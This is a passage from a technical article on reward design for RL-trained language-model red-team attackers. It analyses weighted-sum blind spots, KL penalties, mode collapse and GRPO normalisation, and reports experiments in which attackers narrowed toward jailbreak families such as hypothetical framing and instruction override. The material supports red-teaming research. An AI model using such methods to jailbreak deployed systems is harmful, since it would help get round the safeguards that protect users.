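| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.45 | A and B tie | C |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.45 | A | A |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.45 | A | A |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.45 | A | A |

Here C ranks last under equal weights, even though a developer who wants a balanced attack might choose them. It ranks second under lopsided weights.

Trying more weights doesn't help, because a mixture of A and B in equal parts averages (0.525, 0.525), which beats C on both scores. Under any weighted sum, the mixture's reward is the average of $R_A$ and $R_B$, and an average can't exceed the larger of the two numbers:

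$$\max(R_A, R_B) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}R_A + \tfrac{1}{2}R_B \;=\; 0.525 \;>\; 0.45$$

This holds for every $w$, so testing more weights will not reveal C. The same argument works for any number of attacks and scores. If some mixture of other attacks beats an attack on every score, the weighted sum never selects that attack. An attacker that switches at random between A and B achieves the average of their scores, which matters once the weighted sum becomes a training objective. A rule that ranked each attack by the lower of its two scores would choose C.

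If C improves to (0.60, 0.60), it beats A when $0.60 > 0.10 + 0.85w$, which holds for $w$ below about 0.59. It beats B when $0.60 > 0.95 - 0.85w$, which holds for $w$ above about 0.41. C wins between those weights. More generally, an attack at $(c, c)$ needs $c$ above 0.525 to win outright at some weight. If $c$ is between 0.10 and 0.525, the attack is still Pareto-optimal, but no weights select it.

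At exactly 0.525, C lies on the straight line between A and B, and all three tie at $w = 0.5$. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts such ties as a drawback of weighted sums, even when weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal option, because the weights don't determine which tied option the developer gets.

The improved C is also easy to miss. A developer who trains six attackers, with weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, will see only A and B. A seventh run at 0.5 would find the improved C but not the original. The first six runs would give the same results with either version of C.

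### The theorem and its conditions

Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, proved the general result in two parts. The first is that, for any set of options and any number of scores, the option with the highest weighted sum is Pareto-optimal if every weight is positive. An option that dominated it would do at least as well on every term and better on one, so its total would be higher.

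The argument fails if a weight is zero. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, one option scores (0.8, 0.7) and another scores (0.8, 0.2). They tie when all the weight is on the first score, even though the first option dominates the second.

The second part goes in the opposite direction, from Pareto-optimal options to weights, and assumes that the options form a convex set and that each score is a concave function on that set. A set is convex if every blend of two options is also an option. A score is concave if a blend never scores less than the corresponding weighted average of the two options' scores. Under these assumptions, every "properly" Pareto-optimal option maximizes the weighted sum for some positive weights. "Properly" excludes options where switching to an alternative can improve one score by an arbitrarily large amount relative to the losses in the others. With a finite list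 of attacks, that ratio is always bounded, so every Pareto-optimal attack is also properly Pareto-optimal.

These conditions suit a factory that can divide its budget between two machines in any proportion, but not prompts, since no text is 30% of the way from a role play to a forged email. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026) gives a condition on the scores alone. Adapted to maximisation, it requires the attainable points, together with everything below and to the left of them, to form a convex region. A handful of separate points fails this condition too, because the region they form has a staircase-shaped edge.

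So neither guarantee covers a choice among individual attacks, but a weighted sum may still be able to select every one of them. With C at (0.60, 0.60), the three families fail both conditions, yet each wins at some weight. As in the example, an attack on a finite list can win or tie for first place under some positive weights if and only if no mixture of attacks dominates it. This is Geoffrion's theorem applied to mixtures, which do form a convex set.

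When the options form a continuous curve, an entire stretch of the front can be out of reach. Emmerich and Deutz illustrate this with a rectangular enclosure that should have a large area and a short fence. Every square is Pareto-optimal, because no other rectangle encloses as much with the same length of fence. With equal weights, a square of side $s$ gets a reward of

$$0.5\,s^2 - 0.5 \cdot 4s = 0.5\,s^2 - 2s$$

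This reward falls until $s = 2$ and then rises without limit. If there is enough fence for a side of at most 10, the largest square scores highest, with a reward of 30. If there is enough for a side of at most 3, building no enclosure scores highest. Other weights move the turning point, but none makes a square of intermediate size score highest.

Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, give a geometrical argument for the same limitation: weighted sums can reach every part of a front only if it is convex, meaning that it bulges outward when scores are maximised. They also examine why evenly spaced weights usually give unevenly spaced results, even on a convex front. Each set of weights corresponds to a slope of the front. On a nearly straight stretch, a small change in the weights can therefore move the selected point from one end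 to the other, while at a sharp corner a wide range of weights selects almost the same point. Using more closely spaced weights can fill the resulting gaps, but it can't reach points inside a dent in the front.

### How much of the front is out of reach

How often Pareto-optimal points are unsupported depends on how the points lie, but there is a precise answer for points scattered at random. Hsiao and colleagues took $n$ points spread uniformly over a square. To count the Pareto-optimal ones, sort the points by harm, with the highest first. The $k$-th point is Pareto-optimal only if it has the highest realism of the first $k$, which has a probability of $1/k$. The expected number is therefore

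$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n} \approx \ln n + 0.58$$

For 1,000 points this is about 7.5.

Hsiao and colleagues proved that the expected number of Pareto-optimal points that a weighted sum can select, under some choice of weights, is between $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln n$ and $\tfrac{5}{6}\ln n$, give or take a constant. In a large sample, at most about five sixths of the Pareto-optimal points can be selected this way on average. The share was close to 0.7 in their simulations.

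An older theorem by Rényi and Sulanke gives the exact limit. According to *Expected Size of Random Tukey Layers and Convex Layers* (2020), the convex hull of $n$ random points in a polygon with $k$ sides has about $\tfrac{2}{3}k \ln n$ corners, which is $\tfrac{8}{3}\ln n$ for a square. By symmetry, a quarter of these, or about $\tfrac{2}{3}\ln n$, lie on the part of the hull that faces the top right, where both scores are high. The share that a weighted sum can select therefore tends to two thirds.

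*On sequences of convex records in the plane* (2024) gives a more detailed formula that shows why simulations give a slightly higher figure. For 1,000 points in a square, it predicts about 18.1 hull corners. About 5.5 of these lie on the stretch from the topmost point to the rightmost, counting both end points. This is a quarter of the total plus one, because each end point is shared with a neighbouring stretch. So a weighted sum can select about 5.5 of the 7.5 Pareto-optimal points, or 74%.

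A square has no dents, so the small dents in this case come from the random scatter of the points. Hsiao and colleagues also considered regions whose boundary curves inward, where the number of missed points grows with $\sqrt{n}$, much faster than $\ln n$. By their formula, a shallow dent half a unit long, facing the top right in a region of area 1 with evenly spread points, would cause about 14 Pareto-optimal points to be missed in a sample of 1,000 and about 140 in a sample of 100,000. For the square, the numbers are about 2 and between 3 and 4.

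The small dents may not matter much in some applications. *Pareto-depth for Multiple-query Image Retrieval* (2014), which used Pareto fronts to search for images, attributes only minor differences in performance to them. They could matter more in red teaming, because attacks with nearly equal scores may still expose different weaknesses. But the fractions shouldn't be taken as estimates for red teaming, since there is no reason to expect the scores of real attacks to be spread evenly over a square.

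### What the geometry leaves open

The theorem shows that a weighted sum can miss a Pareto-optimal attack. Whether this happens with a real target depends on how the attacks on that target score on each objective, which has to be measured. Work in engineering suggests that it is risky to assume the front is convex. De Weer and colleagues studied software that decides where to put material in a structure. They found that the overall front consists of pieces from several local fronts and can have dents and gaps, although researchers in that field often report smooth, convex fronts.

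Similarly, each family of attacks might have its own trade-off curve, for example if making a role play more lifelike also makes the target's response less harmful. Where two such curves cross, the combined outline has a dent, even if each curve bulges outward. Attacks near the dent are unsupported. This is a reason to expect some dents when the families are very different, but it doesn't show how large they are.

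The shape also depends on the scale of the scores. Taking the square root of every score preserves their order, so the same attacks remain Pareto-optimal. But in the original example it moves A to (0.97, 0.32), B to (0.32, 0.97) and C to (0.67, 0.67). At equal weights A and B now get 0.65, and C wins. Squaring the scores instead lowers even the improved C from 0.60 to 0.36, below the 0.46 that A and B get at equal weights, and no weights can make it win. A harm score from a classifier or a rubric has no natural scale, so whether an attack is unsupported depends partly on arbitrary choices in the scorer's design. Errors by the judge can also make an attack unsupported. If the judge scores the harm of the improved C more than 0.15 too low, C can't win at any weight.

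Adding a third score, such as diversity, to the reward can help C but doesn't always. Suppose there are three specialist families, each with 0.95 on one score and 0.10 on the other two. With equal weights, each specialist gets about 0.38, so an attack with 0.45 on all three scores wins. But if A, B and C have the same diversity score, the new term adds the same amount to each and C still loses. The winner can also change during training. If a penalty for repetition lowers the rewards of A and B by 0.10 each, both fall to 0.425 at equal weights and C wins with 0.45. The theorem applies only to a fixed set of scores, so an attack that no weights can select at the start of training may become selectable later.

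If the Pareto front for a target curves inward between attacks that each excel on one measure, a weighted sum may be unable to select attacks with middling scores on every measure. A developer can select a Pareto-optimal attack with the top score on any one measure by putting nearly all the weight on that measure. But no weights will select an attack that is fairly harmful and fairly realistic if some weighted average of more extreme attacks' scores is higher on every measure.

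This prediction is only about scores. C is a pair of numbers, and the theorem doesn't connect it with any technique or type of harm, such as privacy leaks or bad financial advice. One judge's scores could place a vulnerability at C while another's place the same vulnerability at A.

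## What training turns the weighted sum into

A serious objection to the argument from geometry is that it treats the weighted sum as a way of picking one attack from a list, but a trained attacker is a policy. It can write A on one attempt and B on the next, and training raises its average reward over all attempts. If it writes A 30% of the time and B 70% of the time, its average score lies on the straight line between the scores of A and B, and the same is true of mixing any two policies in any proportion. The averages that randomised policies can reach therefore form a convex set, which has no dents, so weighted sums miss nothing.

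Qiu and colleagues prove this for reinforcement learning with a finite number of situations and actions. The reachable averages form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. If policies can be stochastic, choosing actions at random, then the policies that maximise a weighted sum for some positive weights are exactly the Pareto-optimal ones. If policies must be deterministic, always taking the same action in the same situation, the maximisers are still Pareto-optimal, but some Pareto-optimal policies do not maximise any weighted sum. Language models normally sample their words at random, so the result for stochastic policies seems to apply to attackers.

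### Good averages and missing attacks

Both propositions are correct, but they apply to a policy's average scores, not to single attacks. A policy that always writes C scores lower on both measures than an even mix of A and B, which averages (0.525, 0.525). So although C is a Pareto-optimal attack, always writing C is not a Pareto-optimal policy, and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

Writing C occasionally doesn't help either. If a policy writes C in 10% of its attempts, replacing those attempts with an even mix of A and B raises both averages by 0.0075. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore gives C a probability of zero. The weighted sum can reach all of these policies, but none of them finds the weakness behind C.

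This matters because a red team's main product is a list of weaknesses. A developer who learns about A and B can't find C by averaging them, and C may still work after A and B are fixed.

The disagreement is about whether the averaging happens before or after judging how good an outcome is. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a setting called expected scalarised returns, in which a rule scores each complete outcome and the results are then averaged. Suppose the rule gives each attack the lower of its two scores. A and B each get 0.10, so a mix of them also gets 0.10, and C wins with 0.45. If the rule is applied to the averaged scores instead, the mix gets 0.525 and beats C. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) warn of this kind of gap, where a policy can look best on average and still score zero on every run.

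A weighted sum gives the same result whether the scores are combined for each attack and then averaged, or averaged across attacks and then combined. So it can't favor attacks that do fairly well on both scores over a mix of attacks that each do well on one, if the average scores are the same.

The guarantee also gives the developer little control over the mix of A and B, because every mix scores the same when the weights are equal and no mix scores highest when they differ.

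### The optimum under a KL penalty

Most attackers train with a KL penalty, which changes the answer. Written out in full, with $R(x)$ for the weighted reward of attack $x$ and $\beta$ for the weight on the penalty, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x) R(x) - \beta \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

To find the best policy, define a distribution that multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

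$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $R(x) = \beta\,[\log p^*(x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(x) + \log Z]$. After substituting this into the objective, the reference terms cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the unique optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives this proof and suggests viewing training as an attempt to match the distribution $p^*$.

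Under this formula, the effect of a gap in reward depends on its size relative to $\beta$. With equal weights, A and B have rewards of 0.525 and C has 0.45, a gap of 0.075. If the reference model writes all three families equally often, C's share of the optimal policy is

$$p^*(C) = \frac{e^{-0.075/\beta}}{2 + e^{-0.075/\beta}}$$

| $\beta$ | C's share of attacks | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one C |
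|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 15 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 29 |
| 0.02 | 1.2% | 257 |
| 0.01 | 0.03% | about 10,800 |
| 0.005 | 0.000015% | about 20 million |

So a KL penalty gives C a nonzero probability, which the plain weighted sum does not. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that if the reference model gives every option some probability, the optimum does too, and presents this as protection against mode collapse. But the protection may be very weak in practice. At $\beta = 0.05$, a tester would find C within a few dozen attempts. At $\beta = 0.01$, C makes up about 3 attacks in 10,000, so a batch of 1,536 attacks, the size Tava uses, has only a 35% chance of containing one. At $\beta = 0.005$, a tester is unlikely to see C at all.

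Whether an attacker misses a vulnerability thus usually depends on the probability of sampling it and the sampling budget. The claim that no weights select C applies to the limit in which the penalty vanishes. With a penalty, it is more useful to estimate how many attempts it would take to find C. That number can change by a factor of several hundred thousand when $\beta$ changes by a factor of ten.

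The optimal policy also depends on how often the reference model writes each family. If $\beta = 0.05$ and the reference model writes C 80% of the time, with A and B sharing the rest equally, the optimal policy writes C 47% of the time despite C's lower reward. If the reference model writes C only 1% of the time, that falls to about 0.2%. A family's reference probability is the total over all the ways of writing it, so a weakness that many natural phrasings can trigger starts with an advantage over one that needs an unusual phrasing.

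For this reason, even an attack with the highest reward can be hard to find. The improved C, at (0.60, 0.60), has the highest reward at equal weights. Suppose the reference model writes it once in 10,000 attempts. At $\beta = 0.05$ its share rises to only about 4.5 in 10,000, while at $\beta = 0.01$ it rises to 15%. Lowering the penalty therefore helps find a rare attack with a high reward, but it makes the original C almost disappear. A developer who doesn't know which kind of attack is missing can't tell whether to raise or lower the penalty.

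### Why equally good attacks don't stay equal

Under the formula, two attacks with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) make this point about correct answers to a question in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. If the reference model writes one correct answer three times as often as another, so does the optimal policy. Training often narrows output far more than the formula predicts. The two main explanations concern what happens on the way to the optimum and whether the model can represent the optimum at all.

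Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study training without a penalty. They consider a simple learner that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and follows the exact gradient of average reward. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and its advantage $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average, then

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

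Each outcome's advantage is multiplied by its probability, so if two outcomes are equally good, the more common one gets the larger push and becomes even more common.

For example, suppose an attacker writes successful attack $i$ 30% of the time, equally successful attack $j$ 10% of the time, and failures otherwise. The average reward is 0.4, so both successes have an advantage of 0.6, but the products of probability and advantage are 0.18 and 0.06. If we follow the equation until failures make up 5% of the output, the ratio of $i$ to $j$ grows from 3 to about 11, and at 1% failures it is about 24. Growth slows as failures disappear, because the advantages shrink, but the ratio never falls back to 3, where the KL-penalised optimum would have kept it.

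This can happen even without sampling noise or poor exploration. In one experiment, Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The learner found both early on but then almost always went to the one with 35 paths. A vulnerability type that many prompts can trigger would have the same kind of advantage over one that few prompts can trigger, even if both were equally harmful and realistic.

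The theorem covers plain average reward, so it doesn't show that collapse is inevitable with a KL penalty. In a small simulation by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, with 100 actions and two separate rewarded regions, the learner kept both regions at every positive penalty they tried. But in language models a penalty isn't always enough. Sinha and colleagues trained models with a KL penalty on puzzles that have many correct answers and counted how many of these the models could produce. GRPO, the group-based method Tava also uses, recovered 16%, 32% and 10% of the answers in three kinds of puzzle. When they divided each reward by the outcome's frequency in its group, the figures rose to 44%, 90% and 61%, which suggests frequency was a large part of the problem.

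Dymetman offers a reason why the penalty can fail, starting from rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Without a penalty, an attacker that repeats one successful attack forever gets the same average reward of 1 as an attacker that writes thousands of different successful attacks. With a very small penalty, the ideal optimum is close to what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its failures removed and its successes in their original proportions. This would be an excellent result for a red team.

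However, a real model may be unable to represent that distribution, in which case training produces a different one. One of Dymetman's examples has five possible outputs, three of them successful. One candidate policy succeeds 93% of the time and spreads its successes in the reference proportions. Another succeeds 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. Calculating the objective from these numbers shows that the narrow policy scores higher whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.064, because the extra five percentage points of success then outweigh the lost variety.

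Dymetman also trained a tiny language model to write sequences of three symbols, with success defined as the first symbol matching the last. Nine sequences succeed. Each symbol the model wrote could depend only on the previous one, so it couldn't learn the rule properly. At $\beta = 0.2$ it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol throughout. At $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97% on one of them. Other settings of the same model came much closer to the filtered model but succeeded less often. Even a model that could represent the filtered model exactly collapsed when the penalty was small, because the steep early gradient led it towards a single sequence first.

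These are toy models, and real attackers are far more flexible. Still, any language model can easily memorise one good attack, but it is much harder for it to reproduce all of another model's successes in the right proportions while avoiding all the failures. This gives some reason to expect the same pressure in larger models.

### Measured narrowing in trained attackers

Two experiments from November 2026 tracked the narrowing in actual attackers. In both, Tava trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to attack a smaller Phi model, which usually trained at the same time to resist, and rewarded the attacker only for success. After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 behaviours outside its training set. Tava then calculated the attacker's diversity retention, which is the average embedding distance between attacks on the same behaviour, divided by the same average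 for the untrained attacker. Because each comparison is within one behaviour, diversity retention reflects variety in how the attacker pursues a goal, not in the kinds of harm it looks for.

In Tava's experiment with three runs of 24 attacker updates, diversity fell in all three runs, though in two it rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value before falling. It first dropped below 0.75 at updates 12, 10 and 11 respectively. The share of behaviours on which the attacker's first attempt succeeded rose from at most 4% to 73%, 58% and 81% by the last update. An evaluator who looked only at the success rate, or stopped after two updates, would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

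The mix of successful attacks changed too. An automatic labeller sorted them into seven families:

| Family | First three updates | Last three updates |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical framing | 14.4% | 63.2% |
| Format transformation | 53.2% | 15.7% |
| Instruction override | 16.8% | 7.7% |
| Contextual manipulation | 10.4% | 11.1% |
| Role play | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Obfuscation | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Authority claims | 0.7% | 0.0% |

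The first column covers 541 successes and the second 5,616. The attacker had a few early successes with obfuscation and authority claims, but these families had almost disappeared by the end. The final share of successes that used hypothetical framing also varied between runs (79%, 63% and 32%), so a single run would give a misleading idea of which weaknesses matter most.

Some of the measured decline is because attacks became longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing only attacks of similar length raised the final retention from 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, which is still a clear loss.

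To look for the cause, Tava ran three further versions of the training, once each:

| Version | Retention at update 12 | Retention at update 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Target also trains | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Target stays fixed | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Target also trains, attacker's learning rate halved | 0.995 | 0.705 |

The attacker narrowed even against a fixed target, so the cause wasn't simply that the target learned to resist its attacks. The timing of the narrowing is less certain, because single runs can vary considerably. The first two versions were identical until after the second update, yet their retention already differed by 0.16 at that point.

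The successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks at each of 72 updates in the three earlier runs. We would expect this if some kinds of attack work better than others, and it means even a perfect filtered model would have lost some diversity. In the first three updates, successful attacks had 73%, 77% and 87% of the spread of all attacks on the same behaviours. The trained attackers ended at 64%, 60% and 62%. These figures come from different sets of behaviours and are only roughly comparable, but they suggest the attackers lost more variety than filtering out failures would explain.

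The attackers' favourite openings point the same way. In the version where the target also trained, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of attacks around updates 7 to 11, and in 83% to 88% by the end. Around the time it was still uncommon, attacks with that opening succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. Removing the failures once would raise a 16% share to only about 24%. But each update starts from the attacker's current output, not from the reference model's, so the same advantage can compound. About seven rounds of such filtering would bring the share to 85%. (This is a rough calculation, since an update is not a full filtering step and the most common opening can change.)

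Tava reaches a similar conclusion, that the narrowing probably begins between the judge's score and the attacker's next batch. This causal link is untested, because nobody measured whether an update made particular successful attacks more likely. A single judge also decided what counted as success, so its preferences could account for some of the advantage.

The range of attacks these attackers produced narrowed with no competing scores in the reward and a weight of only 0.005 on the KL penalty. A narrow set of findings from an attacker trained on several scores is therefore weak evidence that its weights were badly chosen.

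### Diversity belongs to a set of attacks

A single attack can be harmful or realistic on its own, but it can't be diverse on its own. This makes the diversity term different from the others in the weighted reward. The average harm of a mixed policy is the corresponding mix of the separate policies' averages. Diversity doesn't behave like this. One simple measure is the probability that two randomly chosen attacks come from different families:

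$$D(\pi) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of attacks from family $i$. A policy that writes only A or only B has a diversity of 0, but an even mix of the two has a diversity of 0.5. The measure is nonlinear in the policy, and adding it to the objective can produce results that no weights on harm and realism could.

Suppose that harm and realism have equal weights and that diversity has weight $w_d$, so the attacker maximises

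$$\sum_i p_i R_i + w_d\Big(1 - \sum_i p_i^2\Big)$$

without a KL penalty. If $w_d$ is at most 0.075, the best policy is still an even mix of A and B. Above that, C's share is $\tfrac{1}{3} - 0.025/w_d$, which is 8% for $w_d = 0.1$ and 21% for $w_d = 0.2$. The attack that no weighted sum of its own scores could select now has a regular place in the output. This works only if the diversity measure can tell C apart from A and B. (The KL penalty does something similar, because it too depends on the whole distribution. With a uniform reference model, it is equivalent to a bonus for randomness.)

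A training program has to turn this property of the whole set into a reward for each attack. Nicolicioiu and colleagues did this in a puzzle where a model must find a path through a graph. They sampled four answers at a time and gave each a diversity score equal to the share of the other three that used entirely different parts of the graph. If three answers take one route and the fourth takes an entirely separate one, each of the three scores 1/3 and the fourth scores 1. The same fourth answer would score 0 if the other three all overlapped with its route. Adding this score to the reward led the model to explore noticeably more kinds of route than standard training did.

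When the comparison includes past attacks, as it does for Hong and colleagues, the reward also changes during training. If familiarity lowers the rewards for A and B by 0.10 each, as in the earlier example, C's share of the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.01$ rises from 0.03% to 86%. But the attacker can respond to this change only after it has written C at least once. Until then C remains very rare, and the novelty reward does not make it any easier to find for the first time.

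If the attacker finds C, the novelty of C begins to fall in turn, and the optimum moves again. There may be no fixed policy for training to settle on. The final attacker may have stopped writing A only because A had become familiar, even though the target is still vulnerable to it. To measure coverage, an evaluator therefore needs the record of everything the attacker wrote during training, not just a sample from the finished model.

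## What changes when a weight is changed

When an attacker keeps finding the same few weaknesses, developers can change a weight and train it again, but the result is hard to predict. A score's influence on training depends on both its weight and how much the score varies from one attack to the next.

### Written weight and actual influence

Because GRPO and similar methods compare attacks within a group, only the differences in a score affect training, and a score that varies a lot has a large influence. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, express this as a correlation between each score and the advantage. If the scores are uncorrelated with each other and the group is large, then with weights included it is

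$$\text{Corr}(s_k, A) = \frac{w_k\, \sigma_k}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of score $k$ and $\sigma$ that of the total reward.

Suppose harm is a yes/no flag, the diversity score has a standard deviation of 0.05, and both have a weight of 1. If half the attacks succeed, the flag has a standard deviation of 0.5, so harm has ten times the influence of diversity. But the flag's standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a success rate $p$, so it shrinks as successes become rare.

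| Success rate | Standard deviation of harm | Influence of harm relative to diversity | Groups of 16 with no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 10 to 1 | almost none |
| 10% | 0.30 | 6 to 1 | 19% |
| 1% | 0.10 | 2 to 1 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.6 to 1 | 98% |

So the same weights push the attacker harder towards diversity on the hardest targets. This may help, since an attacker that never succeeds has to try something else. But a diversity score doesn't measure how promising a new attack is.

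The ratio of 2 to 1 is also an average over very different groups. At a 1% success rate, 85% of groups contain no success, and in those groups only diversity varies. In a group with exactly one success, harm has a standard deviation of 0.24 and about five times the influence of diversity, so no fixed weight balances the two scores in both kinds of group.

Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, and this makes the weight irrelevant when every attack fails:

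$$A_i = \frac{w_d\,(d_i - \bar d)}{w_d\,\sigma_d} = \frac{d_i - \bar d}{\sigma_d}$$

Here $d_i$ is the diversity score of attack $i$. The weight $w_d$ cancels, so cutting it to a tenth does not change the update from these groups. Their advantages are as large as those in groups where some attacks succeed.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, saw the consequences in language-model agents doing household tasks in a text game. The agents received a large reward for finishing and a small one for predicting what they would observe next. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the small reward. The advantages were about equally large in all three cases, and all three agents ended with a success rate of 1% or less. In the main runs, the agents learned to predict almost perfectly but accomplished nothing. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance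 returned to that of agents trained without the prediction reward.

The cancellation holds only while the small reward causes most of the variation within a group, so another penalty of similar size can weaken the cancellation. The same arithmetic applies to a red-team attacker whose target refuses nearly everything. Whether training would fail as badly probably depends on how easily the attacker can raise its diversity score without attacking.

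Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$ also changes the effect of the KL penalty, as if the rewards were left alone and the penalty's weight were multiplied by $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the penalty restrains the attacker only a tenth as much relative to the reward. This happens on the behaviours where the reward contains the least information about harm.

### Normalising each score separately

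The remedy that Ichihara and colleagues propose is to normalise each score before adding them up:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{s_k(i) - \bar s_k}{\sigma_k}$$

With equal weights and $K$ uncorrelated scores, each score then has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, or 0.71 for two scores. Whether a score runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100 also no longer matters, though squaring a score still changes the advantage.

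The experiment used translation from English to Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability reward varied more. Under standard GRPO, a small Llama model raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. With separate normalisation, both scores rose slightly, readability to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. GPT-4o-mini, as an outside judge, preferred this model's translations to the untrained model's 69% of the time, while it preferred the standard GRPO model's to the untrained model's 36% of the time.

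Song and colleagues normalise each reward separately in CoFiBreak. They give attack success a weight of 1, the strategy reward 0.7, and each of two embedding rewards 0.21. Because of the normalisation, these weights reflect each reward's actual influence more closely than weights on raw scores would.

Within a group, though, the attacker still maximises a weighted sum, with effective weights $w_k/\sigma_k$, so an unsupported attack can't have the highest advantage.

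Noise is a more practical difficulty. If a judge gives every attack a realism score of about 0.80, with random errors of around 0.01, those errors hardly matter in a plain sum. But separate normalisation divides them by 0.01, which gives them as much influence as the harm score. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for GRPO. For a given amount of noise in the reward, the minimum error in the estimated update is inversely proportional to the reward's variance, so halving the reward's standard deviation quadruples the minimum error. Realism scores seem particularly prone to this problem because Slater and colleagues found a narrow range of ratings and weak agreement between judges.

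Song and colleagues limit the problem with a floor. They divide the strategy reward by its standard deviation or by 0.1, whichever is larger, and use a floor of 0.01 for the embedding rewards. A strategy reward with a standard deviation of 0.02 then gets a fifth of the influence it would have had without the floor. *DVAO* (2026) goes further and gives more weight to scores that vary more, on the view that low variance usually means noise, which is nearly the opposite of equalising influence. Which approach is better depends on why a score varies so little, and that can't be determined from the variance alone. A graded harm score that barely moves may be noisy, or its small changes may be the first sign of a weakness in a target that refuses almost everything.

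Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Wang did, is not always safe either. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained small models to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, the smallest model used the correct format 76% of the time with standard GRPO, 81% with separate normalisation, and 0% without any division. Presumably the correctness reward outweighed the format reward because its range was wider.

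These choices also change how training divides probability between answers when the reward includes a diversity bonus. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates this split for two answers. With groups of four, one answer should end up with 87.5% of the probability without normalisation and 68.6% with it. A trained model with 9 billion parameters ended at 69.5%. With groups of eight, the predictions are 79.2% and 71.3%. With groups of two, both answers in a pair get the same bonus, so it has no effect and one answer ends up with all the probability. A published diversity weight is therefore hard to interpret without the group size and the normalisation rule.

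### When behaviour doesn't follow the weight

Even a large change in a weight can have little effect if one score is much easier to earn than another. Liu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. When they lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, the share of overlong answers on a set of competition problems changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only when the weight was 0.25. Writing a short answer is so much easier than writing a correct one that the model learned to do it at almost any weight. When the model earned the length reward only for correct answers, its behaviour changed more predictably with the weight.

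Something similar seems likely in red teaming, where writing a readable sentence is easier than writing a successful attack. Lowering the weight on readability by a quarter may change nothing, and a developer could wrongly conclude that readability wasn't restricting the search.

Reweighting can also make every score worse. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a reference reward with three reweighted versions for training a model that turns written descriptions into formal process models. The reference reward gave better results on every measure of quality, including those that the new weights favoured. The paper's explanation is that with weights of 3:1:1, one score largely decides the ranking within each group, and the model's outputs may already be too similar on that score to provide a useful signal. Ideally, changing the weights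 in a weighted sum selects a different point on the Pareto front, but here the reweighted models fell short of the front.

The results for CoFiBreak are more encouraging, but they don't show a simple trade-off between success and diversity either. Song and colleagues tested variants on 30 harmful behaviours, with five attempts at each. Removing the strategy reward lowered diversity from 0.259 to 0.235, as expected, but it also lowered the success rate per attempt from 66.7% to 57.3%. When they scaled all the diversity weights together, the attacker succeeded at least once on all 30 behaviours at about a third of the usual setting, on 28 at the usual setting, and on 22 at about twice the usual setting.

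Another sweep raised only the weight on differences within a group, from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.4. Diversity rose from 0.255 to 0.282 to 0.321, while success per attempt rose from 50.7% to 53.3% and then fell to 36.0%. A moderate diversity reward may help the attacker explore, while a larger one competes with the reward for success. However, there are so few behaviours that each one changes the share broken by 3.3 percentage points, so only the larger differences mean much.

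### A sweep of the coverage weight

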